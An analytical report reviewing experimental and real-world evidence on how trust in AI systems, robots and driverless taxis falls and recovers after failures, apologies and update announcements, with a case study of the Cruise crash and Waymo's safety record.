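The researchers fitted a statistical model in which each participant has either high or low trust at any moment. They used it to infer each participant's trust level from their choices and to estimate how likely trust was to change after each event.

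| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
| Failure with a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure with an apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure with a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure with a denial | 88% | 0% |

Announcing a remedy was the best of the four responses at winning back trust, as in Pareek and colleagues' experiment, although the robots in this study became no more reliable. One successful delivery was about twice as effective as the announcement. Denial was best at preventing a loss of trust, perhaps because participants couldn't see what had gone wrong. Denial came last in Pareek and colleagues' experiment, where participants had seen the AI's mistakes for themselves.

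In the game, trusting the robot to deliver alone had a lower expected score than steering it by hand. Steering earned 30 points, while a delivery by the robot alone earned 50 if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed. With a 75% success rate, letting the robot go alone earned (0.75 × 50) − (0.25 × 100) = 12.5 points on average. Any message that persuaded people to rely on the robot would therefore have lowered their expected delivery score, though the points don't account for the effort of steering. The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87% to match steering.

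Sixteen people are too few to support much confidence in these percentages. Every failure also came with a message, so some of the 10% recovery after a long explanation might have happened without one. And each round used a differently named robot, so participants never found out whether the one with the clean camera did better. A firmer answer would need four randomly assigned groups: one that gets a message and a real improvement, one that gets only the message, one that gets only the improvement, and one that gets neither. The failures would also have to be rare enough that participants couldn't tell from them which group they were in.

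### Explanations, apologies and blame

Other recent experiments mostly compare repair messages. In *Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025), a chatbot either misunderstood the user or failed to understand at all. Apologising, explaining its answer or offering alternative options raised trust compared with no repair, but asking the user for help did not. A journal article by the same two researchers compares the same four responses. According to TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, the study had 261 participants, and the human-like responses (apologies and questions) restored reported trust about as well as the technical ones (explanations and options), but more people went on using the chatbot after the technical ones. Whether the technical responses look better therefore depends on whether a company measures usage or reported trust, and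 neither measure shows how often the chatbot misunderstands people.

The benefit of admitting a mistake seems to extend to physical tasks. Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people build LEGO cars with instructions from a chatbot. Participants trusted the chatbot more when it told them about its mistakes than when it made no attempt to repair trust, and telling them early tended to work better. Klein and colleagues take this as a sign that such messages matter for calibrating trust, but that follows only if the participants who heard nothing trusted the chatbot too little. If its instructions were unreliable, their lower trust may have been better calibrated.

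*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) measured which apologies 162 people preferred, which is different from measuring their trust. Participants read conversations in which a chatbot steered a girl towards stereotypically female careers, invented a citation or got a reservation time wrong. They then compared three kinds of apology, two at a time: a bare "I'm sorry", one that expressed sympathy, and one that explained the error. People generally preferred the explanation, although they favoured sympathy after the biased career advice and had no clear preference after the invented citation. Every apology came with the same successful correction. Participants also could not check whether an explanation was true, and a language model can write a plausible but incorrect account of its error.

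Whether an AI system should take the blame is less settled. *Apologizing artificial intelligence* reports two experiments in which people estimated weights or rated attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser was accurate at first, then made a large error. The details here come from *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by OwnYourAI, which sells AI consulting, so they deserve some caution. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly repair people's reliance on its advice or their confidence in it. In the weight task, an apology that blamed an outside cause repaired reliance better than one that blamed the AI's own limitations. It did not make a significant difference to people's stated confidence.

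In that experiment, the message that blamed an outside cause said the information fed into the AI hadn't included similar images. This may sound to a user like someone else's fault, but it gives an assessor reason to expect the same error on such images unless someone has since added the missing data. The message that blamed the AI described much the same gap, saying that the tool didn't yet support certain features of the image. People relied more on the AI after one message than after the other, although both would give an assessor a similar reason for concern.

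Other studies find that the effect of blame depends on how human the system appears. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* describes an investment game with 193 participants. According to Pareek and colleagues, human-like agents in that study repaired trust better when they blamed themselves, while machine-like agents did better when they blamed something else. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (2022) describes a similar pattern in earlier work. Yet the apology in Pareek and colleagues' own study named no cause and came from an AI that was not designed to seem human, and several participants still took it as a sign of regret.

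Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, surveyed studies from 2020 to 2023 and described inconsistent results across the field, which *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) tries to explain. Because the results disagree, an assessor has no standard correction for the effect of an apology. To subtract that effect from the pharmacy's 25-point rebound, the assessor would have to know how customers understood the failure, what exactly the chief executive told them and whom they blamed. Even then, the laboratory results would give only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

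### When a message tells people something true

It can still be reasonable to trust a system more after a message. People often can't see whether a system has changed or why it behaved as it did, but they can learn this from an accurate message. Without one, they may go on distrusting a system that no longer deserves distrust.

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested a case like this. In a computer game, 38 people fought fires alongside a robot that, halfway through, declined to come when called because it was helping a bystander out of the building. Half of the players were told only that the robot was busy, and the other half were told that it had to help someone evacuate first. The robot behaved identically in both versions and returned after 30 seconds. On a scale from 1 to 10, trust among players who got no explanation fell from 8.11 to 4.26 and recovered to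 6.21 by the end. Among those who got the explanation, it fell from 7.95 to 4.74 and recovered to 7.89. The explanation was true and relevant, so the players who heard it had better grounds for their judgement.

The result was less impressive on a longer questionnaire, where trust fell by 6.35 points over the game without the explanation and by 5.79 points with it. Webb and colleagues treat this as further support because only the first decline was statistically significant, but the two declines are nearly the same size. The experiment also didn't include a robot that gave the same explanation but did nothing useful. Players couldn't have told the two robots apart, so that one would presumably have regained just as much trust.

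Pareek and colleagues' results can also be read in favour of messages. The AI was as accurate in the third round as in the first, yet people who received no message trusted it less than they had in the first. If first-round trust is the standard, they trusted the AI too little, and announcing the improvement would have corrected this. But by that standard, people who read about an update trusted it too much, because their trust ended higher than it began. The standard is debatable, since people who have just watched an AI's accuracy collapse for no apparent reason have grounds to be more cautious than at the start. If they believe a new model has replaced the old one, they also have reason to hope it will be more accurate than the old one ever was.

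The experiments show that messages can change trust even when they carry no information, but not how often this happens after real incidents. Random assignment breaks any link between what people hear and how good the system is, whereas real companies may be more likely to announce a fix when they have one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies announce a specific technical fix after 90% of repairs that work and 30% of repairs that don't. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise a customer's confidence in the repair from 50% to 75%. Participants who trusted Pareek's AI more after the update message may have been applying a rule that works well for ordinary software.

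A specific announcement is harder to fake than a vague one about improved safeguards. If the pharmacy announced that its chatbot now refuses questions about combining medicines and refers customers to a pharmacist, anyone could test the claim in a minute. Customers would also learn what the chatbot still can't do, which could lower their trust where it ought to be lower.

People also have to penalize false announcements when they come to light, and it is discouraging that the students in Kim and colleagues' second experiment punished a proven lie only mildly. Kim and colleagues recommend that managers create stronger incentives for honesty, either by trusting people more for telling the truth or by trusting them less for lying. Even the students' mild penalty depended on an outside body having audited the applicant's files.

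## Does trust follow what the system actually does?

The experiments on apologies and announcements mostly kept a system's performance the same and varied what people were told. To learn whether trust follows performance, researchers have to vary how well the system works and measure whether trust changes too. If trust follows performance poorly even in a laboratory, where people see a lot of a system in half an hour, the trust reported in a poll of the pharmacy's customers is unlikely to follow it more closely.

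### Trust when people can see the score

Trust responds to performance when people see the results. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran three experiments with almost 3,800 people recruited online. Participants read about real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. After 20 predictions, a screen showed how often they and the model had been right, and they then made 20 more. Yin and colleagues counted how often participants switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it, and asked them how much they trusted it.

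In one experiment with 1,042 people, the model got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 predictions right. People who saw a higher score switched to the model's answers more often afterwards and reported more trust. This happened whether the researchers told them beforehand that the model was 50% or 90% accurate.

Another of the experiments compared the influence of claims and results. The 1,994 participants read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, or read nothing about its accuracy, but all saw the same predictions, which were 80% accurate. The claim explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before they saw its score, and 1.4% afterwards. So the claim lost most of its influence once people had a result to compare it with, which suggests that trust doesn't only reflect what companies announce.

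However, participants never learned whether any single prediction was right, so they didn't have to work out the model's accuracy from experience. Seeing the score screen was more like reading an independent tester's published error rate for the pharmacy chatbot than like using the chatbot. Trust also lagged behind the model's current quality. In the second half of the 1,042-person experiment, every model made identical predictions, yet people who had seen a score of 55% relied less on their model, with no way of knowing that it was now as good as everyone else's. Customers are in the same position after a software update, because the record they remember belongs to the old version.

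Trust can also rise after disappointing news. People who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80% agreed with it more often afterwards. Yin and colleagues suggest that these people were comparing the model with themselves, since only 3.4% of participants in that experiment had done as well as the model. This explanation came from an exploratory analysis and didn't fit people who had read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55%. If it is broadly right, trust partly measures whether a system beats the user's own guesses. That is a low standard for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, because most customers know little about drug interactions.

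Other experiments are less consistent. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers with very different accuracies (3%, 76% and 97%) and found that trust was never higher in a less accurate classifier than in a more accurate one. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), about 150 people used an image-detection system whose accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same, and the change had no detectable effect on their trust. Some had noticed the change, since among people who corrected the system's mistakes, those who saw it improve agreed more strongly that it was updating properly than those who saw no change. Having to correct the system lowered trust whatever happened to its accuracy, perhaps because the task drew attention to its mistakes.

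People may also respond to an accuracy figure without understanding it. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants judged whether texts were deceptive, with a machine's help. They trusted the machine more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy, although 50% is no better than a coin toss. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers explained the percentage as a frequency.

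### Algorithm aversion

People can also turn against a system that performs better than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies with 2,367 people. In three, participants used application data to predict how well real business students had done. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants saw the results of a statistical model, a human forecaster (usually themselves), both or neither, and then chose whether the model's or the human's forecasts would determine their bonus.

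The model was more accurate on average in every study. The table covers the four studies that included people who had seen neither forecaster's results, and compares those people with others who had seen both. The confidence scale runs from 1 to 5.

| Task and human forecaster | Extra error in human forecasts | Confidence in model: saw neither → saw both | Confidence in human: saw neither → saw both |
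|---|---|---|---|
| Students, oneself | 15% | 3.04 → 2.63 | 2.70 → 2.66 |
| Airlines, oneself | 97% | 3.40 → 3.29 | 2.85 → 3.03 |
| Airlines, oneself (larger repeat) | 90% | 3.75 → 3.36 | 2.92 → 2.90 |
| Students, another person | 15% | 3.30 → 2.87 | 3.11 → 2.97 |

People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both forecasters' results, and 610 of them saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. The pattern was weakest in the first airline study, where it wasn't statistically significant among people who had seen the model do better. It was significant in the repeat, which had 1,036 participants.

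Participants who had seen neither forecaster perform were more confident in the model than in the human, so they did not dislike algorithms from the start. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, likewise found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. People may lose trust because they start with high expectations. Dietvorst and colleagues had told participants that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model, but its forecasts missed students' true rankings by about 23 percentiles on average. Losing some confidence in the model seems reasonable, but betting on a worse forecaster was a mistake. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for people's own forecasts.

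The model's accuracy didn't change in any of these studies, so the fall in confidence couldn't reflect a decline in quality. People were learning how accurate the model had always been. The fall from 62% to 35% at the pharmacy may be similar. If customers had assumed that the chatbot never gave dangerous answers, they were correcting that assumption, and an assessor can't infer from the fall that the chatbot has got worse.

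Reliance can also recover without the algorithm becoming more accurate. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

This is fairly old work on simple statistical models that produced one number at a time, so it shouldn't be taken to show how people react to current AI systems. Newer experiments use image classifiers and robots. They also vary things that Dietvorst and colleagues did not, such as how serious an error is, when it happens and whether it happens again.

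### How bad the error is and when it happens

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine being either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. They watched an AI system classify 14 images. For most participants, the system made exactly one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was either severe or mild, and it came first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

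Trust averaged 3.35 after a mild mistake on the last image and 2.72 after a severe one. People should care about severity, so this part of their response is sensible. In the military role, trust after a severe final mistake was 0.85 points lower than among people who saw no mistake at all. In the social media role, the gap was 0.55 points and not statistically significant. Freel and colleagues conclude that people are more forgiving when less is at stake. That may be true, but with about 23 people in each group, a real difference of half a point could easily have failed to reach significance.

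Timing is harder to justify as a reason for changing one's trust, since one mistake in 14 is the same error rate wherever it falls. Average trust was similar whether the mistake came first (3.11) or last (3.01). The large drop appeared when a mistake was both severe and last, and the evidence for that combined effect weakened (p = 0.08) when Freel and colleagues excluded people who saw no mistakes. The overall effect of severity also looks smaller than they report. They say severity accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust that the other factors don't explain, but their test statistic implies about 1%.

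A recent error can deserve more weight than an earlier one. If a system gets 13 images right and then fails, it may be deteriorating, whereas a failure followed by 13 correct answers may mean it is improving. One participant who saw the mistake at the start said the system went from a bad tool to a "surprisingly really good" one. But this system wasn't improving, and the participant's trust recovered during an ordinary run of correct answers. The pharmacy's customers could regain trust in the same way in the three months after the incident, because almost any run of answers about medicines will appear free of errors.

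Freel and colleagues asked about trust straight after the last image and didn't ask again later, so their experiment can't show how long the effect of a recent error lasts.

### When the system fails again

Repeated failures ought to damage trust more than a single one, and repair messages do seem to stop fully restoring it at some point. *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023) describes an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these responses had fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Esterwood warned that a robot which then improved might never get the chance to prove it.

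This may not be undertrust. In Esterwood and Robert's *Having the Right Attitude*, an earlier experiment with 100 people, a robot fetched ten boxes in a virtual warehouse and picked the wrong one on the third, sixth and ninth attempts. A robot that fails three times in ten deserves less trust than people would have given it after two correct boxes. If its apologies had fully restored their trust, they would have trusted it too much. To show that people are unforgiving, an experiment needs a robot that stops failing and participants who still distrust it after it has succeeded often enough for them to tell that it is now reliable.

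The earlier experiment also found that how well a repair message worked depended on people's prior attitudes to robots. This effect was strongest after the second error, especially for promises. Trust might therefore recover differently at two companies that gave the same response to the same failure, because one had more enthusiastic customers.

Trust doesn't necessarily fall further with each failure. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six shape puzzles, taking turns with a real robot. The robot failed during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip one. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 6.66 after the first puzzle, which had no failures, and 5.69 after the first failure. It didn't change significantly after the next two failures. Tabatabaei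 and colleagues cite earlier work by Nesset et al. that found the same pattern, with the sharpest drop at the first failure.

One explanation is that the first failure teaches people that the robot can fail, and the later ones mostly confirm it. Another is that little was at stake. The failures were harmless by design, and the researchers had warned participants to expect minor errors. A customer whose chatbot gives a second dangerous answer after a promised fix learns that the fix didn't work, which is worse than learning that the chatbot can fail. Nesset et al. tested a similar case and found that a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

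Tabatabaei and colleagues also compared 18 people who saw the same failure three times with 36 who saw three different failures. The difference in trust between the groups wasn't significant (p = 0.36), although they write in the abstract that repeating the same failure did less damage. The groups differed clearly only in how intelligent they thought the robot was, and only after the second failure. With so few people, the study could have missed an effect on trust. The distinction matters a great deal to an assessor because a repeated failure suggests that a fix didn't work, while a new kind of failure suggests a different fault. There is no good evidence yet that an assessor could use a trust score to tell the two apart.

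The robot's reaction to its own failure mattered more. Sometimes it carried on as if nothing had happened. Sometimes it said something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to fix any problem. In the remaining cases it named the mistake and apologised, and if it had misplaced or dropped a piece, it also corrected the problem itself. After misplaced pieces and failed grips, people trusted the robot more when it acknowledged the failure in either way than when it stayed silent. After a freeze, acknowledgement made no significant difference.

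In this study, trust was not significantly higher when the robot identified and corrected its mistake than when it vaguely admitted that something might be wrong and left the work to its partner, even though the second robot is clearly less capable. Most of the gain in trust, at least here, came from the robot saying that something might be wrong. Some added trust is reasonable, since someone can step in when a machine notices its mistakes.

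### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He was writing about hazards such as nuclear power, where an accident is a definite event that everyone hears about, while safe operation mostly consists of nothing happening. He also thought distrust sustains itself, because people who distrust something avoid the experiences that might change their minds.

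Several findings about machines fit his claim. Yin and colleagues describe experiments by Yu et al. in which people used an automated system to find faulty items in a simulated factory. People's trust settled at a level that matched the system's accuracy, but failures changed their trust more than successes did. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, trust recovered only partly when the AI's accuracy returned to its original level without an accompanying message.

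Other results fit Slovic's claim less well. In Mangalindan and colleagues' small study of delivery robots, a failure ended a period of high trust (12% to 33% of the time) about as often as a success ended a period of low trust (21%). Over longer periods, trust can grow without any improvement in the system. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Alzahrani et al. in which people trusted a robot more after several sessions even though its error rate stayed constant, and one by Kahr et al. in which logistics staff came to trust an imperfect AI planning system as they learned to anticipate its suggestions. Some of that extra trust may be deserved even though the system itself was no better, because a person who knows where a system goes wrong can use it more safely. Slovic's claim seems to hold for single events over a short period, but it is less reliable as a forecast of trust over months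 of use.

Even where trust is quicker to fall than to rise, people may not be making a mistake. Suppose someone is unsure whether a system fails once in 10 uses or once in 100. A failure is ten times more probable under the higher rate, so it multiplies the odds of that rate by 10. A success multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. The number of successes needed to cancel one failure is

n = ln(10) / ln(0.99/0.90) ≈ 24

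The gap widens as failures become rarer. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier example of the pharmacy's update, it takes about 2,560 successes to cancel one failure. A customer who received a dangerous answer and then asked the chatbot one question a week would need about 49 years of good answers to cancel it. Someone with perfect judgement who had only their own experience to go on would therefore lose trust suddenly and regain it very slowly.

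So when users regain trust in a system that rarely fails within three months of a failure, their own experience can't justify that trust. Good evidence about the software update could, because the old failure is weaker evidence about new software.

### Following a robot that has just failed

People sometimes keep relying on a machine right after watching it fail. The best-known example is a mock fire at Georgia Tech, which Paul Robinette and colleagues reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot labelled as an emergency guide led each volunteer to a conference room, and for some volunteers it performed badly on the way. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), a hidden researcher steered it into the wrong room and round in circles. The corridor then filled with artificial smoke, an alarm sounded, and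 the robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway the volunteers had come in through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform poorly. In another version, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' concern that people "seem willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" after seeing it make mistakes.

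The experiment was small. TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots* reports 42 volunteers in total, most of them college students, which leaves only about 16 for all the additional versions. If 13 people saw the robot fail and all 13 followed it, the true share of people who would refuse could still be as high as 21%, using the 95% limit that the rule of three approximates. Because everyone followed, the experiment can't show whether the robot's earlier failure weakened people's trust without changing what they did.

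Following the robot was also not an obvious mistake in the main experiment, since there was smoke in the corridor and the robot was pointing to a real exit. Volunteers in a university study may have guessed that the fire was staged, or assumed that nobody would let a robot lead them into danger. The researchers observed reliance under time pressure, and people who felt they had no better option could have relied on the robot without trusting it much. The dark-room version is better evidence of overtrust, since a safe way out was available and the robot's advice was plainly bad, but it involved very few people.

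The result also depends on the setting. The Georgia Tech Research Institute suggests that the robot may have become an authority figure in the emergency, and notes that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people didn't trust a robot that had made mistakes. Members of the same team had also studied evacuation on a screen in Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, where people in a virtual maze chose whether to use a robot as a guide. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2019), the three researchers acknowledged that their experiments partly supported and partly contradicted their own theory of trust. The simulations are the closest thing to a replication of the mock fire, and their results were the opposite. Tabatabaei and colleagues' participants, who were not in a hurry or in danger, also lowered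 their trust as soon as the robot failed.

The mock fire therefore suggests that people under pressure may keep relying on a machine whatever they have seen it do, not that people generally ignore a machine's failures. Someone in pain at two in the morning may ask the pharmacy's chatbot about painkillers a week after reading about the man in hospital, so steady use after an incident should not reassure an assessor.

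### Falls and recoveries as evidence

A fall in trust is usually better evidence than a recovery. In most of these experiments, trust fell because people had seen a real failure. It rose for many reasons unrelated to improvement, including a few sentences about an update, a run of correct answers that the old system would also have given, and growing familiarity with a system whose error rate hadn't changed.

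The first fall in trust after a public incident is an exception, because the assessor already knows about the incident. The size of that fall depends on what people had expected, how serious the failure seemed and how recently they heard about it. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants lost confidence in a model that was still as accurate as before and better than the alternative, so a large fall doesn't show that a system is unusually dangerous or that people would be safer without it.

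A later fall in trust that news coverage can't explain is more useful. It could still be a false alarm, since even asking people to correct a system's mistakes can lower their trust in it. But checking needlessly does less harm than missing a new fault. If trust in the pharmacy's chatbot fell from 60% to 50% in a month with no headlines about it, the assessor should ask to see the chatbot's recent answers on drug interactions.

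## What happened to trust and safety after driverless-car incidents?

Driverless cars offer the best chance outside a laboratory to compare trust with safety, because they have safety records of a kind that nobody keeps for a pharmacy's chatbot. Companies in the United States must report their cars' crashes to the federal government, and Waymo also publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate and compare it with the rate for human drivers. When a company recalls its cars, which now often means sending them new software, it must describe the fault and the remedy in a public filing, so outsiders can check later whether the fault came back.

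Cruise lost its permit, and eventually its business, after one crash. Waymo kept expanding through a series of recalls. Tesla changed its driver-assistance software under federal pressure, and the regulator then checked whether the change had worked.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran her over and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled forward to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet and injuring her severely.

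*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what the taxi did from two investigations that Cruise paid for. The taxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She cleared the lane but then stopped in the next one. The software's predictions were consistent with the other car hitting her, but it made no allowance for that. When she landed in front of the taxi, braking immediately would have avoided hitting her, but the command to brake came about half a second later.

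The software then classified the crash as a side impact, which triggered a pullover instead of an emergency stop. The taxi moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote operators had connected to it. One of its cameras showed the woman's lower legs the whole time. The taxi stopped again because a wheel was slipping, and might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure. The designers had not prepared the car for this kind of crash, so presumably every other Cruise taxi had the same weakness.

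By the time Cruise briefed officials the next day, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging. Outsiders learned different amounts:

- Journalists saw a video that ended at about the moment of impact.
- San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise.
- California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, says it saw only part of the video and heard about the dragging from another agency. Cruise staff say they played the full video, though over a poor internet connection, and admit that they didn't mention the dragging.
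- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, received the full video within hours of its meeting, but Cruise's first two written reports to the agency left out the dragging.

Cruise kept its other taxis on the road. The DMV received the full video in mid-October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driving nationwide, updated its software and recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. Cruise said publicly that it was "profoundly remorseful" and wanted to earn back public trust.

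Cruise and GM also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told officials, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a state regulator. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors. They found that Cruise's leaders had fixated on correcting news stories that blamed the taxi for the original collision, and had an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They also concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. That conclusion deserves some caution because the firm's clients were the companies under investigation, its lawyers interviewed no regulators, and a forensic review couldn't settle which video the DMV had seen. The report did not cover the safety of the cars, so an assessor couldn't use it to decide whether Cruise should return to the road.

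### Distrust of the car and distrust of the company

Over those three weeks in October, the DMV learned that a Cruise taxi would drive off with a person trapped underneath it, and that Cruise had not pointed this out. Cruise's silence was evidence about the company, but the dragging was evidence about the car and would have been just as worrying if Cruise had announced it the same night.

Koopman argues that Cruise had to shut down its service mainly because of the communication mistake rather than the crash. If so, a more candid company with an identical car might have kept its permit, and an assessor who assumed the suspension reflected only the car's safety would have been misled.

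A company's candour still matters for safety, because regulators learn about most failures from the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe fleet has a 10% chance of a serious incident in a year and an unsafe fleet has a 70% chance. If companies report everything, a year without a reported incident has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3, in favour of the safe fleet. If companies leave out half of their serious incidents, the chance of a year without a reported incident is 95% for the safe fleet and 65% for the unsafe one, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. The DMV therefore had good reason to give less weight to everything else Cruise had told it, even though the cars had not changed.

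The loss of trust revealed very little about how often Cruise's taxis crashed. Researchers later identified 50 Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024 that were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. They couldn't calculate a crash rate, because Cruise hadn't published its mileage.

Cruise had not resumed its driverless service when GM stopped funding its taxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise's cars may have become safer after its apology, the appointment of a new safety officer, the recall and the software update, but there were no driverless miles afterwards on which to measure any improvement.

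The closure took Cruise's cars off the road, but other companies' cars still posed a similar hazard. Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* describes a Waymo car that hit a metal barrier eight months after the Cruise crash, then scraped five parked vehicles as it tried to pull over with the barrier hooked to it. According to Bauranov, federal records for the two years after the Cruise crash show that driverless taxis kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. People who lost trust only in Cruise may have mistaken an industry-wide problem for one company's.

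### How often Waymo's cars crash

Waymo is the only driverless-taxi company whose crash rate outsiders can estimate with much confidence. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did so in July 2026 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver, and the human drivers about 222 billion.

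Companies must report bumps that ordinary drivers would never mention, so the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Across all companies, only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those, or about 1.3 per million miles. The table shows the results reported in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) and the study's abstract.

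| Comparison | Waymo's rate relative to human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin (small sample) | 4% higher |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Crashes involving no other vehicle | 85% lower |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle running into the back of it | 40% lower |

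The study probably understates Waymo's advantage because it counts only the human drivers' crashes that police heard about, and drivers fail to report about half of their crashes. But the researchers had to rely on their own judgement and on descriptions the companies wrote. Given the gap between Phoenix and San Francisco, a national figure for safety or trust may be a poor guide to any particular city.

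IIHS was much less impressed with the federal data. The researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records, and about a quarter of the reported crashes had happened off public roads, had happened with the automation switched off, or weren't real crashes. Until a rule change in 2025, scraping a car's underside on the way into a car park counted as a crash. Companies don't have to report their mileage or say whether a human was supervising. Teoh and colleagues consider reading every description by hand unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS's president concluded that the current system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion.

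An assessor needs continuous monitoring after an incident. A study published in July 2026 with data ending in 2024 can't show whether Waymo's cars became safer or more dangerous when public opinion changed in 2026.

In Waymo's own figures, which run to the end of June 2026, the injury crash rate is 82% below the human rate, almost the same as in the IIHS study. About four-fifths of the miles in Waymo's figures were driven after the IIHS data end, so the rate doesn't seem to have risen much as the fleet grew. However, the two comparisons use different definitions of a crash, and a cumulative figure could hide a few months with a higher rate.

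### What the public thought in 2026

Americans' opinion of driverless cars is far lower than these crash rates would justify. In May 2026, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 adults whether a driverless car or a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in. Only 7% chose the driverless car, while 65% chose the car with a human driver. USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May. Only 9% considered autonomous vehicles safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport, although IIHS had found 71% fewer crashes for Waymo in Los Angeles. The difference between autonomous taxis and services such as Uber (12%) wasn't statistically significant. Some respondents may also have worried about how other drivers would react to a driverless car, which isn't quite distrust of the car.

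Few of these people had ridden in a driverless car themselves. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, 5% said they had ridden in one, and 71% said they would be uncomfortable doing so (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Among those who had ridden in one, 40% were extremely or very comfortable with the idea, compared with 5% of everyone else. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) puts the share who had ridden slightly higher, at about 7%. Riding may make people more comfortable, or people who are already comfortable may be more likely to ride, and a single survey can't show which.

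The longest series available shows little sign that trust rises and falls with safety. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) gives a confidence index of 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. Between the 2023 and 2026 surveys, Cruise closed and Waymo's driverless mileage multiplied. The good and bad news may have cancelled out, or people may not have been paying attention. The index also covers self-driving vehicles in general, so it couldn't isolate a loss of trust in one company.

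People do seem to notice some long-term change. In the same YouGov poll, 38% thought driverless cars had become safer over the previous five years and 22% thought they had become less safe. An assessor who asked only whether people would ride in a driverless car would miss these views.

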